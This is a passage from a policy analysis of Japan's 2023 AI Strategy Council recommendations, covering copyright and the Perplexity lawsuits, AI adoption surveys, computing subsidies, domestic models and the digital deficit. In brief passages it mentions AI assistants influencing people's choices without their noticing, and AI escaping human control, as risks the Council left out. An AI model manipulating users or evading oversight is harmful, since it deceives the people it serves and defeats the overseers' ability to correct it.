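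The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and it does not excuse output that copies a work. The members wanted experts to clarify both points, and a panel at the Agency for Cultural Affairs published its interpretation in March 2024. For example, a company may normally include an illustrator's drawings among the millions of images it uses to train a general model. If it trains a model on her drawings to produce pictures that reproduce their creative content, the exception does not apply. A user who generates a picture in her general style does not infringe her copyright, because the law does not protect style, but a picture that closely resembles a particular drawing the model learned from probably does infringe.

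The guidance was useful and did what the Council had asked, but it doesn't bind the courts, and neither it nor Article 30-4 entitles the illustrator to payment or to know whether a company used her drawings. A separate government panel concluded in May 2024 that creators and AI companies would need to combine law, technology and contracts. This approach most helps creators who can afford lawyers or have something that AI companies want to license. A Council member had raised a similar problem in 2023, pointing out that publishers' legal departments understand copyright but individuals posting their own work often do not.

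Newspapers were the first to test the law. Perplexity, an American company, runs a search service that answers users directly by summarising web pages, which gives them less reason to visit the original sites. On 7 August 2025 three Yomiuri Shimbun companies sued it in the Tokyo District Court for about 2.17 billion yen, basing the claim on a licence fee of 16,500 yen for each of 119,467 articles. The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025) gives the sum as $1.47 million, which is too low by a factor of ten. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued on 26 August, each seeking 2.2 billion yen (about $15 million), according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025).

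Nikkei and the Asahi said that Perplexity had ignored a file on their sites meant to keep automated programs out, and had used articles meant for paying subscribers. They also alleged unfair competition, saying the service had cited them as the source of wrong answers. Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* listed their case as ongoing. Perplexity disputed the claims in both suits, according to two May 2026 entries in the OECD's record of AI incidents, *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* and *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use*. A ruling may not settle what developers can train on, because the newspapers mainly object to Perplexity copying articles to answer questions.

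One Council member feared that if Japanese companies were too considerate towards creators, foreign AI companies would train on Japanese content first and sell products with the same appeal. The fear was reasonable, but Article 30-4 applies equally to foreign and Japanese developers, so it could not give Japan a head start. In October 2025, weeks after users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 began making clips that resembled Japanese anime, the Japan Cartoonists Association published a joint statement calling for AI companies to get permission, disclose their training data and pay creators fairly. A Council member who thought the copyright law was basically sound had already suggested in 2023 discussing how to pay rights holders, while admitting that Japan's existing compensation schemes had problems.

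### Jobs

The members expected generative AI to threaten a wider range of work than earlier systems had, including writing, illustration and the professions. They asked officials to collect research, respond if necessary, and consider retraining as part of the wider effort to get companies using AI.

Japan's unemployment rate stayed close to 2.5% through 2025, with no sign of mass job losses. But the rate is weak evidence about the occupations the members had in mind, because a freelance illustrator who loses half her commissions still counts as employed, and a company short of staff may leave clerical posts empty without dismissing anyone. Officials also seem to have turned their attention elsewhere. Job losses were not among the fourteen AI risks that the Council's interim report matched with relevant laws in 2025.

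### What the list left out

The members did not mention sexual deepfakes, although the technology was already available. The 2025 list included them. The members also left out people's dependence on AI. At the 26 May meeting, one member had said that conversational AI raised questions about emotional manipulation and the relationship between people and machines, and wanted the guidelines to cover these questions.

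A government consumer panel returned to the subject in a draft outline on 26 November 2026. Its officials wrote that an AI assistant's influence on people's choices can build up without their noticing, which makes it hard for them to protect themselves or seek redress. They acknowledged that researchers were still studying how far AI use causes such harm, but they wanted safeguards that do not depend on consumers recognising it. Unnoticed harm is a difficulty for the policy of relying on existing law first, because civil claims and complaints usually begin with someone who knows they have been harmed. The outline did not yet contain specific measures.

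The most serious omission was the loss of human control over AI. The members knew about the concern, since their annex described the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. They said they had listed the currently conceivable risks broadly, but they neither included this one nor explained why they disagreed with the letter. The closest they came was to encourage research on controlling generative AI in order to stop people from using it for fraud or weapons.

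One possible reason is that the products of May 2023 were mostly chatbots, which answered questions and did little on their own. Another is that the members' method gave them nothing to recommend. In the 2025 list of risks, officials wrote "none" when naming laws relevant to the escape from human control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. They could name at least one law for every other risk, though for people becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI it was only the general law on suicide prevention. The duties the government proposed in November 2026 cover a related danger, unexpected behaviour by an AI.

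## Getting Japan to use and build AI

In the Tentative Summary, the AI Strategy Council asked ministries to try AI first and set an example for companies and local governments. It also wanted public and private bodies to share data more easily, and asked for a quick review of the official standards for digital skills, learning materials for every age group, and investment in start-ups. For AI development, it asked for public money for computing power and data, and wanted private firms to build the models. By 2026 far more people and firms in Japan were using AI. Developers also had more computing power, but none had built a model close to the leading ones.

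### How many people use it

In three surveys, the communications ministry has asked people in four countries whether they have ever used a generative AI service. It has also asked managers whether their firms use generative AI for at least one task. The results are in its annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026).

| | People, fiscal 2023 | People, fiscal 2024 | People, fiscal 2025 | Firms, fiscal 2024 | Firms, fiscal 2025 |
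|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% | 55.2% | 86.4% |
| **United States** | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| **Germany** | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| **China** | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 98.1% |

Japan was still last in every column, but its gap with the United States among individuals fell from 42 percentage points to 17 in a year. The 27% that the Yomiuri quoted in an October 2025 editorial came from the fiscal 2024 survey and was soon out of date.

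The newest figure probably overstates use in the whole population. According to the white paper's appendix, the ministry surveyed 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries through online panels in January and February 2026. It took equal numbers from six age bands, so teenagers, 92% of whom had used AI, counted as much as people in their sixties, a third of whom had. Nobody aged 70 or over took part. The earlier surveys left out teenagers, but among Japanese respondents aged 20 and over the figure was 52.2%, still almost double the year before.

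Other surveys from around the same time gave similar results. A government consumer panel found that 55% of people aged ten and over used generative AI (*10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査*, 2026). The mobile operator NTT Docomo's research institute put the share at 51%, up from 27% in February 2025 (Telecompaper, *Generative AI use in Japan nearly doubles as mobile habits shift*). Use was still rising in the autumn, including among older people (*Generative AI Use on the Rise*, 2026).

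However, only about 30% of Japanese users used AI almost every day, compared with more than 40% of users in each of the other three countries. Among people in Japan who had never used it, 39% said they did not know how to use a text generator, about twice the American and German shares. The Council's learning materials for all ages were supposed to solve this problem.

### What firms do with it

The figure for firms needs more caution. The ministry surveyed managers at companies that had at least ten employees and had already begun to digitalise, and it excluded managers who did not know their firm's policy on AI. Teikoku Databank, a credit research company, surveyed 10,312 firms in March 2026 and found that 34.5% used generative AI, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The share was 63.6% among firms with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer. Most Japanese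 companies are small, so Teikoku Databank's figure is the better guide to how far AI has spread through the economy. The ministry's survey is more useful for comparing countries, because it used the same method in all four.

Jiji Press' *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024) reported that 46.8% of Japanese firms in the ministry's first survey used generative AI in their internal work, compared with 84.7% in the United States and 72.7% in Germany.

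Japanese firms have mostly added AI to existing work. According to the 2026 white paper, 27% of them had no organised effort to change how they worked with AI, compared with 1.4% of American firms. Among firms with such an effort, a quarter of those in Japan had connected AI to their own data, compared with more than half in each of the other countries covered. About 62% of Japanese managers expected AI to save time and only 32% expected better products or services, while managers elsewhere put better products first.

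Saving time is still worthwhile in a country short of workers. Ainico, a small housing and care group in western Japan, gave 21 employees from ten divisions weekly training for a year, with help from consultants. It told the ministry that the tools these employees made saved 2,247 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time employee works. But such savings do not by themselves give a company something new to sell, and the Council had hoped that Japanese AI services would compete abroad.

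Large Japanese companies are also less impressed with AI than their foreign competitors. In February and March 2026, the consultancy PwC surveyed about 3,000 people at companies with sales of at least 50 billion yen. Only 9% of Japanese respondents said AI had exceeded expectations, against 38% in the United States, 18% in China and 17% in Germany, as RYT9 reported in July 2026. クラウド Watch's *日本の生成AI活用、9割普及も効果は足踏み* (2026) summed up the survey as 90% adoption with stalled results. This is consistent with Teikoku Databank's finding that nearly 90% of the firms using AI had benefited from it, since AI can help a firm without exceeding its expectations.

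### The government as a user

In May 2023 several ministries were testing generative AI on public information only, because they feared leaks. The Digital Agency later built its own service, Gennai, for tasks such as searching laws and drafting text. The agency opened it to its roughly 1,200 staff in May 2025, and about 80% of them used it within three months. The government then planned to extend it to more than 100,000 officials across the ministries in 2026.

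The ministries set an example, but they took two years to get beyond small trials, and by then many companies had bought similar tools. Gennai may matter more as a market for Japanese developers than as an example. In December 2025 the agency invited them to offer models for officials to try, which could give them a large customer as well as grants. The number of officials who log in does not measure whether citizens get better service, the other benefit the members expected.

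The Council's request on start-ups is further from being met. Sakana AI, which former Google researchers founded in Tokyo in 2023, was worth more than a billion dollars within about a year. But investors put less than a trillion yen into all Japanese start-ups in 2024, far below the government's target of 10 trillion yen a year by fiscal 2027.

### Why computing power and data came first

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly until it predicts text well. The number of calculations this takes is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations. Developers had found that models improved fairly predictably as they increased the numbers of parameters, tokens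 and calculations. One member therefore told the AI Strategy Council on 26 May that the more Japan invested in computing power and data, the faster its AI development would go.

Another reason was that the members worried the government would slow down the development of models if it tried to direct the work itself. A slow state project might back an outdated design, whereas any developer can use chips and good Japanese text. The members wanted developers to catch up with the leaders first and then improve on them.

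This reasoning was sound, but chips also become outdated, and a country can buy enough of them for many small projects without having enough in one place to train a leading model. A company with 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, could repeat the training of GPT-3 in under five days. Training a model at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 calculations would take the same chips nearly five months, and the most advanced models need considerably more computation.

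### Who got the money for chips

On 16 June 2023, three weeks after the Council adopted its paper, the economy ministry approved up to 6.8 billion yen for Sakura Internet to install about 2,000 of these chips. Sakura's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, was a member of the Council. In April 2024 the ministry approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies, including up to 50.1 billion for Sakura. The following month it approved up to 42.1 billion for SoftBank. The Council's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, was an outside director of SoftBank's parent company.

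This does not show that either man influenced the awards. The ministry granted them under a 2022 economic security law, and the government had made cloud services eligible in December 2022, before the Council existed. Sakura was also one of the few Japanese-owned cloud companies able to take on the work. Still, the members recommended spending that one of them stood to gain from directly. The Tentative Summary lists Tanaka's post but does not explain how the members handled the conflict of interest. The case for public computing power was strong enough that he could have stayed out of that recommendation without weakening it.

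In February 2024 the economy ministry began GENIAC, a programme that helps selected developers pay for computing power and connects them with possible customers. It chose ten projects in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third. The state also expanded its own computing capacity. ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer at a national research institute, opened fully in January 2025. Many research groups share its 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. By comparison, the American company xAI had 100,000 chips at a single site in 2024.

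The computing shortage that the members described seems to have eased for developers of small and medium-sized models. In 2025 Sakura sharply cut its profit forecast after selling less AI computing than planned. Japan is still very short of the capacity needed to train a leading model, and Sakura's low sales may be partly because few Japanese companies are trying to train one.

Later plans are much larger. In November 2024 the government promised more than 10 trillion yen of support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030, much of it for making chips. The economy ministry's budget for fiscal 2026 included 387.3 billion yen for Japanese AI models, data and AI for robots. Officials were also preparing to spend about 1 trillion yen (about $6 billion) over five years on a Japanese model through a new company. By comparison, the largest American technology companies together invested several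 hundred billion dollars in 2025 alone.

### Electricity and data

The members expected electricity to be the next difficulty after chips, and asked the government to consider regional data centres, renewable power and more efficient chips. In November 2026 News On Japan reported that the Tokyo power company TEPCO planned to invest about 10 trillion yen by fiscal 2035 in its grid and nuclear plants to meet demand from AI data centres. The plan's scale suggests the members were right, but much of the new capacity will come a decade or more after their warning. Fire and building rules also affect where companies can put data centres, according to members of the regulatory reform council.

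The members wanted national institutes to collect Japanese text, because the available training data was mostly English and a model learns a culture's assumptions along with its language. The National Institute of Informatics collected such text and published the data it used to train its models, so other developers can reuse it. The government has been slower to open up its own records. In June 2026 the regulatory reform members pointed to a bill that would certify businesses to use state data, and warned that without better data, changing the rules might not lead to better AI.

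### How good the Japanese models are

In December 2024 the informatics institute released a model with 172 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3, as one Council member had wanted. It scored better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT two years earlier. The project succeeded as a way to train researchers and study the technology, but the model was far behind as a product.

Companies developed models in different ways. NTT built tsuzumi 2, a small model with 30 billion parameters that customers can run on a single chip, which lets them keep their data on their own premises. ELYZA, which came out of Matsuo's laboratory, trained Meta's open model Llama 3 further on Japanese text. In June 2024 it reported that the resulting model beat GPT-4 on two tests of Japanese. This was an achievement for a small company, but GPT-4 was over a year old, and the tests covered only a small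 part of what a leading model can do. In March 2026 Rakuten released a model of about 700 billion parameters, with support from GENIAC. The model's published files indicated that Rakuten had started from a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Starting from a foreign model makes sense if the aim is a useful service. It does less to help Japan understand and control the technology, which was the Council's other aim, and the developer then depends on a foreign company continuing to publish its work.

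### The digital deficit

The members feared that Japan's digital deficit would grow. It was reportedly about 4 trillion yen when they wrote, and it reached about 6.7 trillion yen in 2024, according to official balance-of-payments figures. At the 26 May meeting, a member had given a lower figure of about 3 trillion yen for IT services alone, and had mentioned a deficit of about 8 trillion yen by 2030 in connection with government cloud services. These figures may not cover the same items. But if the 8 trillion refers to the whole digital deficit, it would be reached with growth of 3% a year from 2024. In an April 2025 report, economy ministry officials projected a deficit of about 18 trillion yen by 2035.

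The forecast was therefore right about the direction, but AI can explain only a small part of the rise so far. The official statistics do not separate AI from other services. The deficit consists mainly of payments for cloud computing, software, online advertising and video, and it was growing before ChatGPT. The yen also fell, so the same bill in dollars cost about 15% more in yen in 2024 than in 2022.

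The same member complained that each ChatGPT subscription sent $20 a month abroad. If five million people in Japan paid that much, the total would be about 190 billion yen a year at late 2026 exchange rates, less than 3% of the 2024 deficit. Companies' payments for AI through cloud services would add to this. Only about a quarter of people in Japan had tried generative AI by the fiscal 2024 survey, so the effect may be clearer in later figures. Building AI in Japan would still send some money abroad, because the chips are imported and count in the goods trade balance.

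### One system or many

The members had left open whether general or specialised systems would become dominant. A few companies have since competed with general models, and businesses have built specialised services on top of those models. Chugai, a Japanese drug company, gives its staff access to the latest models from several suppliers, because a newer one may do the same work at a lower cost. It also runs its own system for designing antibodies.

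Japanese companies have the best chance with specialised products, because they own data that the large AI companies do not. The air-conditioner maker Daikin recorded its engineers at work and developed a system that checks the footage for missed repair steps. Daikin and its partner Fairy Devices won first place in a GENIAC competition. Daikin has also begun to develop its own language model for air conditioning. This work fits the Council's idea of combining AI with Japanese manufacturing, although general models could still take over some of these tasks if they improve enough.

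The Council's claim that anyone could enter the race was true only of services. The communications ministry's 2025 white paper described escalating spending on chips and data centres among developers of large models, led by the big technology companies. The newcomers it named, OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI, had all raised huge sums. DeepSeek is the best evidence for the Council's view, since it came close to the American leaders in early 2025 with much less computing power. But it still owned thousands of advanced chips, and no Japanese company repeated its achievement.

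### The aim of third place

In November 2026 the government aimed to make Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China. A member had suggested something similar in May 2023, describing Japan as a possible fourth pole beside America, China and Europe. A Stanford University ranking for 2023 put Japan ninth, according to 客観日本's *見劣る生成 AI研究開発力・活用* (2025). To come third, it would have had to pass Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates, France, South Korea and Germany. The ranking combines research, education, policy and infrastructure, so a country can rise in it without having a leading model.

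The regulatory reform members blamed slow rule-making for part of the lag. They wrote that AI improves by the month, while officials can take years to decide whether a new service is legal. Foreign companies offer similar services through general chatbots without first settling whether they are legal. Japan has a "sandbox" scheme for testing products outside the normal rules, but approval takes about eight months on average. Regulators may also refuse a trial until a company proves its product is safe, even though the company needs the trial to get that proof.

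This explanation is convincing for self-driving cars and medical AI, but much less so for offices, where no rule stops a company from connecting a chatbot to its own files. For offices, the white paper points to management. Ichiro Sato of the National Institute of Informatics told the ministry that executives should treat AI as an asset that stores a company's knowledge, rather than only as a cost. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of a leading Japanese model, which is probably due mainly to American companies investing far more before Japan's larger plans began.
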